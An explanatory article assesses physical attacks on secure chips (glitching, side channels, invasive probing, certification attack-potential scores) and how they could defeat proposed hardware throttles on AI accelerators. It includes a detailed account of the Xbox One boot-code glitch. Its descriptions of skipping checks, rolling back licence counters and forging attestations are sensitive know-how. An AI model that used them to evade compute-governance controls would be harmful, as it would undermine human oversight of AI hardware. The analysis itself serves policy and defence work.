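# Physical attacks on secure hardware and what they cost hobbyists, firms and states

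## What secure hardware protects and where a throttle would sit

Secure hardware means chips, or parts of chips, that keep secret keys or enforce rules while a potential attacker has the device in hand. Bank cards, SIM cards, printer cartridges and prepaid electricity meters all rely on it. Physical attacks include disturbing a chip's power supply, recording its radio emissions, shining light on bare silicon and rewiring its circuits. Some can be done at a workbench, while others need a semiconductor laboratory. In the past few years, AI policy researchers have proposed using the same kind of hardware to limit what the owner of an AI chip can do with it. Whether such a limit would hold depends on who attacks it, how, and on how many chips.

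### The building blocks

A secure element is a small chip designed to keep keys secret and run cryptography even while an attacker holds it. The chip in a bank card, for example, uses its key to prove to a terminal that the card is genuine, and the key never leaves the chip. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter on the subject, smartcards, which carry such chips, improved through a long fight between pay-TV companies and the pirates who cloned their subscriber cards.

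A laptop has to protect its software as well as its keys. This protection starts with a root of trust, the hardware and fixed code on which every later security check in the device depends. In many laptops, a separate chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) provides it. The TPM supports secure boot, a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature (firmware is the low-level software beneath the operating system). In the sequence described by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the motherboard's firmware compares the boot loader's signature with stored certificates, the boot loader loads the kernel, and the kernel checks the hardware drivers. If the boot loader has no valid signature, start-up stops at that point.

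A chain like this needs a first link that nobody can rewrite. That link can be stored in one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, where each bit is a tiny fuse or antifuse that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. The H100, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres, has such fuses. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) conclude from NVIDIA's patents that the company burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture, and that only one security processor on the chip can read it.

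That key makes attestation possible. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what software it is running. Someone far away can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of multiplayer PC games that use a form of attestation, through the TPM, to keep out cheats.

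A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a general processor, meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operating system. TEEs are usually used on rented cloud servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A circuit on the processor die encrypts each customer's memory with a key that the hypervisor (the cloud company's software for running many customers' systems on one machine) never has. The memory modules and the wires leading to them therefore carry only encrypted data. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer can ask for an attestation, which identifies the code that has started but does not show that it is free of bugs.

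### What changes when the attacker holds the chip

A remote attacker can only send messages. An attacker with physical access to the device can also control its supply voltage, clock and temperature, and can take it apart. *Tamper Resistance* states that if the computer cannot resist tampering, "an attacker can simply change the software." Banks therefore put a cash machine's computer, which is more or less an ordinary PC, inside a safe.

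Many devices erase their keys by cutting power to the memory that holds them, but this can fail when the memory is cold. Below about −20°C, static memory keeps its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it keeps them for minutes. An attacker who has the device can freeze it, cut through the alarm circuit, pull out the memory chips and read them in a test rig.

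Physical possession of a device is not always enough to break its hardware protection. From 2000 to 2005, the chapter's author and a group of students attacked the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor built for banks and housed in a tamper-sensing enclosure, and never found a way through the hardware. They still extracted keys and PINs by sending it legitimate commands in combinations its designers had not foreseen.

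*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, whereas a limit on the use of AI chips makes the users themselves possible attackers. An owner has the chip for years, controls the conditions in the room, and can buy extra chips to destroy while learning how to attack it.

### Sorting attacks by what happens to the package

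Researchers sort physical attacks by what the attacker does to the package, the housing around the silicon.

Non-invasive attacks leave the chip's package intact. *Tamper resistance and physical attacks* (Skorobogatov, 2006) lists tools for these attacks, including a multimeter, a soldering station, an oscilloscope, a logic analyser, a programmable power supply and other electronics workshop equipment. Non-invasive attacks include glitches (brief disturbances of voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings) and reading side channels (physical traces, such as power use, that reveal secret data).

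In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip's package and works directly on the circuit, touching fine needles to internal wires or cutting and rejoining them. *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011), a set of lecture slides, describes such attacks as having almost unlimited power to extract information, given expensive equipment, knowledgeable people and time.

*Semi-invasive attacks* (Skorobogatov, 2005) describes a class of attacks between non-invasive and invasive ones. The attacker removes the chip's package to expose the silicon, a step called decapsulation, but leaves the chip's internal structure intact. The standard example is shining a laser on a working circuit.

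The slides label non-invasive attacks "low-cost", semi-invasive attacks "affordable" and invasive attacks "expensive". This is a fair rough guide, but the class of an attack depends on the product as well as the method. An ordinary server keeps its memory on separate modules, so an attacker can fit an interposer (a board that watches or alters the signals between two components) without opening any package. The H100's main memory is inside the package, next to the processor, so an attacker has to open the package to reach the wires between them.

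Sorting attacks by how invasive they are also matters for inspections, because non-invasive attacks normally leave no trace on the device, and an inspector who looks only for damaged packages would miss them.

### Three places to put a throttle

A chip-level throttle is a limit on computing rate that the chip enforces against its owner. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing scheme into a licence that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Secure boot is already an extreme throttle, since a chip with unsigned firmware does no work. Gentler versions have been proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock features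 on its processors.

The designs differ mainly in where the decisive check sits.

In design A, the manufacturer writes the limit into signed firmware. Secure boot keeps the owner from loading an altered version. A ratchet, which is a version number stored in fuses so that it can only increase, keeps the owner from reinstalling an older release that lacks the limit. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) infers from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 already has both features. A signed release with an exploitable bug stays usable on a chip until someone advances that chip's ratchet past it.

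In design B, one security processor checks a licence or a usage counter. CNAS sketches a hardened security module that blocks the chip from operating unless it has current firmware and, where a regulator demands one, a current licence. Petrie gives the steps for a version that runs in firmware:

1. At start-up the chip looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own device number, a sensible allowance and a serial number higher than any it has used before.
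2. It records the serial number permanently and adds the allowance to its meter.
3. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is a little under six days of work on a chip running at 2 GHz. The natural place for the permanent record is spare fuse memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a hundred bits would last about nineteen months of continuous running. Larger licences would make the bits last longer, but a regulator's refusal to renew would also take longer to have an effect.

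Design C spreads the check over the whole die. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each let one part of the chip work only while the block holds a valid authorization. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. The design exists only on paper and cannot be added to chips already sold, though a firmware update like Design A or B might work on those.

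### What an attacker would aim at

An attacker can try to skip a check, steal a key, roll back a counter or forge an attestation. The designs fail in different places:

| Aim | A: limit in signed firmware | B: counter in one security processor | C: many security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a check | Defeats it | Defeats it | Must succeed in most of the blocks |
| Steal a key | The maker's signing key defeats it; that key is not on the chip | The regulator's licence key defeats it; that key is not on the chip | The authorizer's key defeats it; that key is not on the chip |
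| Roll back a counter | Defeats it if older firmware lacks the limit | Defeats it: used licences work again | No stored counter in the main version |
| Forge an attestation | Hides a limit already broken | Hides a broken limit or a hoard of licences | Does not unlock the chip; may deceive whoever issues licences |

Design C differs from A and B in how it withstands attempts to skip a check. With A, a single fault during the signature check at start-up could let in firmware that imposes no limit. The attacker would have to repeat the fault at each restart, but a machine that runs for months seldom restarts. With B, the attacker can target the licence check, the comparison of the meter with the allowance, or the circuit that halts the chip. B also has all of A's weaknesses if its counter runs in replaceable firmware. Petrie calls firmware schemes of this kind open to sophisticated attacks on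 single points of failure. Design C is a response to that weakness, but its strength depends on the blocks failing independently. Thousands of identical circuits on one power supply may not fail independently, so Petrie suggests randomizing when each block makes its check. Ansari raises a different worry, that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

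A chip needs only the public half of a key pair to check a signature, so an attacker gains nothing by reading that key out. The manufacturer or the regulator holds the private half, and a thief or a bribed employee there could use it to unlock every chip at once without touching any of them. To guard against this, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several organisations. Some variants of B and C do store secret keys on the chip, and extracting those keys is a viable attack.

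How hard it is to roll back a counter depends on the memory that stores it. With ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the contents, use up a licence, and write the old contents back. Signing the record does not help, because the old record also has a valid signature. Fuses resist this because a burned fuse cannot be restored. Design C avoids the problem by having each block generate a fresh random number that the next licence must match. The equivalent attack is to make the random number generator repeat a number.

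A forged attestation deceives people without changing the chip. For example, Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones, and an owner who can forge that proof can stockpile licences. Attackers usually forge an attestation by stealing the chip's private key. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have already done this to a commercial product, extracting the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors by chaining firmware bugs.

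### What the vendors leave out

A threat model is a designer's statement of which attackers a product should withstand. The makers of TEEs exclude most physical attackers from theirs. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads encrypted traffic through an interposer on a server's memory. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of equipment for two earlier attacks of this family at under $50 and about $1,000.

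AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks. Asad and colleagues explain that the customer distrusts the cloud company's software but trusts the company, which controls the building, not to attack the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access, but that overstates what AMD's specification promises. AMD has nevertheless fixed a flaw that required physical access, while maintaining that it was outside the threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

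NVIDIA's threat model, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it, covers "basic physical attacks", including interposers on the memory bus and on PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. It excludes "sophisticated" attacks, which Gu and colleagues take to include decapsulation and probing of the memory inside the package. NVIDIA's promise about the memory bus is weaker than it looks, because the GPU's protection works only alongside an AMD or Intel processor, which encrypts the server's memory under a threat model that excludes interposers.

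All of this protects a cloud customer's data from the cloud provider. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the feature as security for work in "shared or cloud environments", and the machine's operator switches it on. A throttle needs protection from the operator, who has no reason to enable that protection and may have the equipment to tamper with the chip. CNAS warned in January 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies typically do not stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. More than two years later, Ansari still found a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies use and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chip.

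## Naming the attacker and rating the effort of an attack

A regulator who relies on a throttle has to decide which attackers the throttle must stop, whereas the makers of trusted execution environments choose which attackers their products do not defend against. Researchers have drawn up several lists of attackers that help with the regulator's decision, and certification laboratories have a points system for rating how much effort an attack takes.

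### Attackers by class and by motive

In 1991 IBM engineers divided the attackers of tamper-resistant hardware into three classes. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University quoted the scheme in a 1996 paper that is also called *Tamper Resistance*:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system. Their equipment is moderately sophisticated at best, and they usually exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
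- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and potential access to most of the system. They often have highly sophisticated instruments.
- Class III, funded organisations, can put together teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced analysis tools and design new attacks. They may recruit Class II people.

The scheme links good equipment to inside knowledge or large funds, but Anderson and Kuhn already knew of exceptions. Several hundred semiconductor laboratories around the world, some of them in universities, had professional equipment, and Class I attackers occasionally used it in student projects. A focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that cuts and deposits material on a chip at nanometre scale, cost several million dollars, but an attacker on a low budget could rent time on one.

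For Anderson and Kuhn, the critical question was whether the attacker could be alone with the device. A service engineer could have disabled the alarm in a bank's security module on one visit and taken the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they watched the modules and closely controlled service visits. Nobody watches the owner of an AI chip this way unless a regulator has inspectors on site.

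Ansari sorts the likely attackers of AI chips by who they are and what they want. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, and Ansari expects them to look mostly for logical flaws, such as weak firmware checks or mistakes in how a chip validates licences. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also use glitches and side channels, with tools they can buy. States have failure-analysis laboratories, where staff can carry out invasive attacks.

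Ansari argues that a throttle has to make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance. An attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency approaches nuclear material. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit thousands of chips one at a time, and sees a more serious danger in a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture, because it would reach every chip in a production run.

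Petrie designed the many-block throttle (design C) with two attackers in mind. The main one is a well-funded non-state group with hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips in secret, for example a project with $1 billion. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and $1 billion spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 for each. The more ambitious case is a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. It may have helped design or manufacture them, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

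Which defences work depends heavily on whether the attacker needs secrecy. A clandestine project has to worry that inspectors will find opened packages and that suppliers will wonder why it is renting a FIB. A state that has openly left an agreement has neither worry. Ansari's evidence of tampering would show other governments what that state was doing, but it would not keep the chips locked.

### Hobbyist, firm and state

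None of these lists gives a full set of budgets. RAND (2024) supplied one in a study of how to protect AI model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same five levels:

| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
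| 3. Crime syndicate or industrial spies | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4. Standard operation by a leading state | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so many real attackers fall between two levels. The levels describe operations against organisations, mostly by hackers, so they need some adjustment for chips. Someone attacking a chip has to buy or borrow machines, whereas a hacker can copy software tools for free. But much of what RAND's attackers spend goes on getting into the organisation's systems, and an attacker who owns the chip already has access to it.

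From here on, "hobbyist", "firm" and "state" have these meanings:

| | Hobbyist | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for the attack | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Staff and time | One person, for days or weeks | 10 to 100 people, for up to a year | 100 to 1,000 people, for years |
| Equipment | Workshop tools, with occasional use of a university laboratory | Buys lasers and probing stations, buys or rents a FIB | Owns several kinds of the most expensive machines and employs people who can run them |
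| Design secrets | Published information only | Documents under non-disclosure agreements, former employees | Espionage, or power over a company that designs or makes the chip |
| Chips wanted | One to ten | Hundreds to 10,000 | 10,000 or more |

The budgets and staffing come from RAND's levels, except that the ceiling for industrial spies rises from $1 million to $10 million. The higher figure is more realistic because a firm with thousands of throttled chips has far more than $1 million at stake. RAND also gives $10 million to a state's routine operations, but a state with that budget still has advantages over a firm, such as legal cover and intercepted communications. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading states can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year, but only a handful of operations get close to $1 billion. How hard a state would try to break a throttle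 depends on how high a priority the state gives it.

The numbers of chips are rougher. One is based on Petrie's goal of protecting 10,000 chips, and the others are judgements. Some attackers do not fit any column. For example, Petrie's clandestine project has a state's budget but no more access to design secrets than a firm, and a university group may have a hobbyist's budget and a firm's equipment.

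Ten unlocked chips in a hobbyist's house would hardly matter to a policy aimed at large data centres. It would matter more if the hobbyist found an attack and published it.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Laboratories that certify smartcards rate the effort behind an attack with a points score called attack potential. The EU's current rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. When ENISA released this version, the European Cybersecurity Certification Group had endorsed it but the European Commission had not yet adopted it. ENISA took the method from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on the experience of evaluators and the smartcard industry.

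The method rates the effort of identification and exploitation separately. Identification means finding an attack and making it work the first time, including building any special equipment. It ends with a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation means repeating the attack on one more chip with the script in hand. The person who first finds a glitch attack may spend weeks discovering when and where to disturb the chip. The script records the time and place, so the next attacker doesn't have to search for them.

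ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything with the second, and calls this a worst case, since rival criminal gangs might not share their methods. For a throttle, it is close to the normal case, because a firm that wants to unlock its own 5,000 chips both finds the attack and repeats it.

When a laboratory has to invent a new kind of attack, the time and expertise it spends doing so add points to the score, but only until a date that the certification body sets. After that the technique counts as known, so an unchanged chip can get a lower score a few years later.

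### The six factors

An evaluator scores each attack on six factors, beginning with elapsed time:

| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |
| More than four months | 6 | 10 |

Evaluators may use the last row only when measurements justify extrapolating that far. An attack too slow to be useful counts as "not practical", which puts it in the top band whatever its other scores. In ENISA's examples, an attack that takes a week to extract a lost bank card's keys is useless if the bank deactivates them within days, but a year's work may be worthwhile if the card holds a key that works throughout the system. ENISA suggests a general limit of three to five years, because card issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that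 time. AI chips also lose value as newer ones appear, so an attack that took three years would unlock chips well behind the frontier.

The remaining factors work in the same way. Each pair below gives the points for identification and then for exploitation:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to a few individuals 9/not practical |
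| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 chips 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Time, samples and equipment get more points for exploitation than for identification, presumably because the attacker needs them again for every chip. Expertise and knowledge never get more points for exploitation, since the script can provide much of both.

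A proficient attacker can follow a procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes, while an expert can invent an attack or adapt one to a new target. Operating a focused ion beam (FIB) counts as expert work even when the attack is simple and well documented.

Knowledge of the target covers design information. Restricted information leaves the manufacturer only under a non-disclosure agreement, while critical information stays with teams that strictly need it. The points reflect how hard it would be for an outsider to get the information. Petrie's state attacker, which may have helped to design or make the chip, already has information worth six points under the method.

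Samples are the chips an attacker uses up or needs for comparison. Needing fewer than ten earns no points, which makes sense for bank cards. But if an AI accelerator costs $30,000, nine of them cost $270,000, which alone would stop a hobbyist. ENISA treats an attack as impractical if it needs too large a share of all the chips in existence. If the manufacturer makes *n* chips, the limit is the smaller of 2,000 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) for identification, and the smaller of 500 and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³) for exploitation. With base-10 logarithms and 20,000 chips, the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a product made in the millions, the fixed caps of 2,000 and 500 apply.

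Equipment is the only factor with listed prices. A standard machine costs up to €10,000 to buy, a specialised one between €10,000 and €200,000, and a bespoke one more than €200,000. ENISA's examples of specialised equipment include high-end laser workstations and microprobing stations, which touch fine needles to wires inside a chip. High-end FIBs and electron microscopes are bespoke, while a workstation for causing electrical glitches is standard. This weakens Ansari's assumption that commercial actors will mostly exploit logical flaws, because €10,000 is a small sum to a company with thousands of AI chips.

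Renting a machine can move it into a lower category, and so can the passage of time. GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, applies the same rating points to chips for connected devices. Its *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) warns that bespoke equipment may become specialised and specialised equipment may become standard.

Open samples are chips on which the manufacturer lets evaluators run any test program, or whose secret the evaluators already know. They make it much quicker to find weak spots. The evaluator scores the attack with and without open samples and normally uses the lower total. Real attackers can sometimes substitute what ENISA calls a sibling product, a related chip on general sale that has fewer protections switched on. If a manufacturer used the same security processor in a cheap consumer graphics card and in a data-centre accelerator, an attacker could practise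 on the graphics card.

The evaluator adds the points for identification and exploitation. The attack with the lowest total determines how the chip rates:

| Total | The chip resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential |
| 31 or more | High attack potential |

### Rating one attack from start to finish

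The slides *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015), by the head of the security company eShard, rate an attack on a secure element. The attacker extracts a full key for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, by statistical analysis, for example of the chip's power consumption.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a day: 3 |
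| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 9 |

The points total 26, as in the slides, and those for each entry match ENISA's 2025 tables. That total puts the chip in the moderate band. Thiebeauld compares the total with a requirement of 31, so a chip open to this attack would fail.

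Critical knowledge is the largest single entry, at six points. It counts only towards identification, because the script already contains whatever the first attacker learned from the secret documents. If those documents leaked, the total would fall to 20 and the chip would drop two bands, to basic, even if attackers had no better equipment than before.

GlobalPlatform rates similar attacks on AES, assuming that the attacker has only public information. An attack with ChipWhisperer, a kit with open-source hardware and software for recording power use, scores 17. Attacking a better-protected chip takes a high-end oscilloscope and up to a month of work each time, which raises the score to 23. If finding the attack takes more than a month, the score is 25. Stealing an AES key through a side channel can therefore rate anywhere from basic to moderate, depending on the chip and on what the evaluator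 believes an attacker knows. GlobalPlatform adds that if kits like ChipWhisperer become easier to use, the 17 could fall below 16, the lowest score that earns a rating.

### When every chip holds the same secret

If the key in Thiebeauld's example were a master key, identical in every chip of that model, exploitation would earn no points under ENISA's rule. The script handed over by the first attacker would already contain the key, so the next attacker would have nothing to extract. Losing the nine points for exploitation would reduce the total from 26 to 17.

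Even this drop understates the difference. If each chip has a separate key and takes a day to attack, opening 10,000 chips takes 10,000 days of laboratory work, which is 27 years at one bench or 100 days at 100 benches. If the chips share a master key, the work on the first chip opens all of them. The score does not show this difference because its exploitation part covers the effort of attacking only one more chip, however many the attacker wants to open. The cost of attacking a whole fleet needs a separate calculation in dollars.

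Petrie recommends making each key unique in the variants of design C that store secret keys on the chip, so that reading out one block does not unlock many. Petrie also suggests using different authorization keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage if a thief stole one of these keys from the regulator.

Chips can share code as well as keys, since every chip of a given model normally starts from the same built-in code. An attacker might spend a great deal to read that code out of one chip, find a bug in it, and then exploit the bug on all the others through software alone. The second stage can take little effort. In GlobalPlatform's rating of a purely software-based attack on AES, an expert needs up to a month to develop the attack, but a layman can then run the finished script in less than a day. The total is 14, which is too low for any rating.

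### Why a high rating is no promise against a state

Two attacks with the same total score can differ greatly in price, because a €11,000 machine and a €199,000 machine add the same number of points and an expert's salary isn't counted. The total also combines obstacles that affect some attackers more than others. The need for critical design information is a serious barrier to a hobbyist but may not be one to a state, so it helps to consider each line of a rating with a specific attacker in mind.

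Some attacks in the top band are within a firm's reach. For example, an attack might need more than a month (5 points), experts in several fields (7), restricted documents (2), 20 sample chips (1) and a high-end FIB (5), which gives 20 points for identification. If each further chip then takes just under a week (4), an expert (4) and the same machine (6), the total is 34, well into the high band. A firm with $10 million could afford this, because the 20 chips would cost $600,000 at the price assumed earlier and it could rent the FIB. But it could not open its whole fleet this way, because 10,000 chips at a week each would occupy one machine for about 190 years. In this case, having to repeat the work on every chip provides much more protection than the difficulty of the first success.

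A rating also depends on how long the evaluators spent looking for attacks. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months and says that evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking it. RAND's top level of attacker has 1,000 people for years, and in one year they could put in 12,000 person-months, 4,000 times the evaluators' effort. A high rating means that the evaluators found no attack worth less than 31 points in the time they had, and researchers have later broken certified chips. The high band has no upper limit, so it covers both attacks slightly beyond a commercial laboratory's abilities and attacks that nobody can carry out.

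Thiebeauld adds that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue and covers only a defined list of assets, which may leave out parts of the product. Anyone rating a throttle on an AI accelerator will also have to adapt the method, since ENISA wrote its tables for smartcards and similar devices, and GlobalPlatform applies them to chips for connected devices. An AI accelerator is larger and more expensive than either, and uses more power.

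Finally, the method assumes that the attacker starts by obtaining finished chips. The supply-chain backdoor that worries Ansari most would be added before the chips are finished. A state that had put one into the design could unlock the chips without a laboratory, and a points score for physical attacks would not account for the backdoor.

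## Voltage, clock and electromagnetic glitching

A glitching attacker briefly disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings, hoping to cause an error they can exploit. ENISA estimates that a glitching workstation costs at most €10,000, so even a hobbyist might own one. Most attempts do nothing or crash the chip. The cost of the attack depends on how often an attempt works and how many attempts the attacker can make in a day.

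### How a disturbance becomes a wrong decision

A clock divides a digital chip's work into steps. Between two ticks, signals pass through chains of logic gates, and at the next tick, called the clock edge, storage cells record whatever values have arrived. If a signal arrives late, the cell records the wrong value. The chip therefore computes correctly only while

gate delay + setup time ≤ clock period

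where the setup time is the short spell for which a signal must hold steady before the edge. At 2 GHz, roughly the speed of a data-centre GPU, the whole period is half a nanosecond.

*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a voltage glitch lowers the supply voltage, which weakens the transistors and increases the gate delay until it no longer fits into the clock period. A clock glitch instead shortens the period by inserting an early edge. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the package induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can disrupt signals in one area without affecting the rest. Many large processors generate their fast clock on the die, where attackers can't reach it, so attackers use voltage or electromagnetic glitches instead. Laser light can produce much more localized faults, but the attacker must first open the package.

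A wrong value matters most when it is part of an instruction. The processor may then carry out a harmless operation instead of the correct one, in effect skipping the instruction. Secure boot code typically checks a signature and jumps to an error routine if the check fails. If a glitch makes the processor skip that jump, the chip starts unsigned firmware, so the attacker doesn't need the signing key.

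### Searching for the right setting

The timing of a voltage glitch determines which operation it hits, while its depth and width together determine how severe it is. Depth and width are partly interchangeable, because a deep, short drop can have the same effect inside the chip as a shallow, long one. Useful faults occur in a band between glitches too mild to change anything and those severe enough to reset the chip. This band is often narrow, and nobody can predict where it lies for a chip whose internal design is secret.

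Trying every combination of glitch depth, width and timing is slow. With 100 depths, 100 widths and 10,000 moments, there are 100 million combinations, which would take 58 days at 20 tries a second. Attackers can search faster by learning from failed attempts. A normal response means the glitch was too weak, a crash means it was too strong, and a garbled answer means the strength is about right. Timing is harder to find, because a glitch at the wrong moment doesn't show whether the right one is earlier or later. Attackers therefore try to narrow the timing first, for example by recording the chip's power use and looking for the pattern of the operation they want to disrupt. In an electromagnetic attack, they must also find the best position for the coil.

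The search for glitch settings that work makes up much of the identification cost. Someone who repeats the attack from a script will probably still have to retune the settings, since Hossain and colleagues found that the relation between glitch depth and width has to be fitted again for each bench.

### How many tries an attack takes

Filyurina (2026), in *Probabilistic Characterization of Voltage Glitching Attacks*, argues that researchers have neglected chance in glitching. Chance is the main factor in estimating an attack's cost. Suppose the attacker has found a good setting and each try succeeds independently with probability *p*. The first try fails with probability 1 − *p* and leaves the attacker where they started, so the expected number of tries *E* satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

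With *p* = 1/1,000 and one try a second, the expected wait is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The chance of success reaches 95% after about 50 minutes.

If the attack needs two independent faults in the same run of the chip, both succeed with probability *p*², so the expected number of tries is 1/*p*². For the same *p* and speed, that takes a million seconds on average, or about 12 days, and an attack that needs three faults would take nearly 32 years.

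The expected number of tries is squared only if both faults must succeed in the same try. If the chip kept the effect of one fault while the attacker worked on the other, the attack would take an expected 2/*p* tries, or 33 minutes. A designer who wants it to take 12 days has to make sure that a failed try erases the attacker's progress.

### The Xbox One

Attackers have long used glitching to break products with serious security. Modders broke Microsoft's Xbox 360 console by glitching its reset line. In 2021, researchers in Berlin glitched the security processor inside three generations of AMD's server chips and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. The same year, another Berlin team glitched the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor for embedded devices. These chips are old, and none of these results gives a value of *p* for a current AI accelerator.

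The Xbox One is a better guide to what a strong design can achieve, because Microsoft built it with glitching in mind. It launched in 2013, and the first public break of its start-up code came in 2026. Its designers, like a throttle's, had to secure the device against its owner. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) contrasts this with PC security, which protects the owner.

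The Xbox One's main chip, made by AMD, contains a small security processor that runs before anything else. Its boot code is in read-only memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the conference abstract for the talk that revealed the break, describes every later layer as disposable, because breaking one version of the software does not help with decrypting or running the next. An attacker who wanted lasting control therefore had to break the boot code, which Microsoft had kept to about 19 kilobytes of instructions and reviewed heavily. Hacker News commenter mike_hearn, who summarized the talk, says the boot code contains no bugs.

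Microsoft also put obstacles in the way of glitches. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, the most detailed written account of the talk, gives these:

- The processor pauses for a random time at 37 points. Of about 300,000 instructions that it runs during the boot code, nearly half do nothing except waste time.
- Fuses switch off the diagnostic codes that had shown Xbox 360 modders how far start-up had got, and the console has no reset pin that an attacker could use.
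- Thirteen checkpoints keep a running hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the steps so far. The processor halts if a step is missing.
- A memory protection unit confines each part of the boot code to its own compartment, so that a fault in one part does little damage elsewhere.

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the original 2001 Xbox but had never glitched hardware, began his attack in early 2024. He first measured the current the chip drew, and after hundreds of automatic reboots he made the processor skip the check that kept the diagnostic codes off. He could then use the codes to follow the progress of each start-up.

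He next aimed at the moment when the boot code copies data from a flash chip that the console's owner can rewrite. A fault there made the processor jump to an address he had planted in the data. The memory protection unit still restricted the code he ran, so he needed another fault earlier in the same start-up. That fault made the processor leave a set-up loop too soon and never switch the protection on. With the protection off, the copying fault needed different settings, and finding them took millions of reboots, which wore out several flash chips.

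The finished attack, which Gaasedelen named Bliss, gives full control of the security processor before it checks any signature, so he did not have to glitch the signature check. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles because the flaw is in the silicon.

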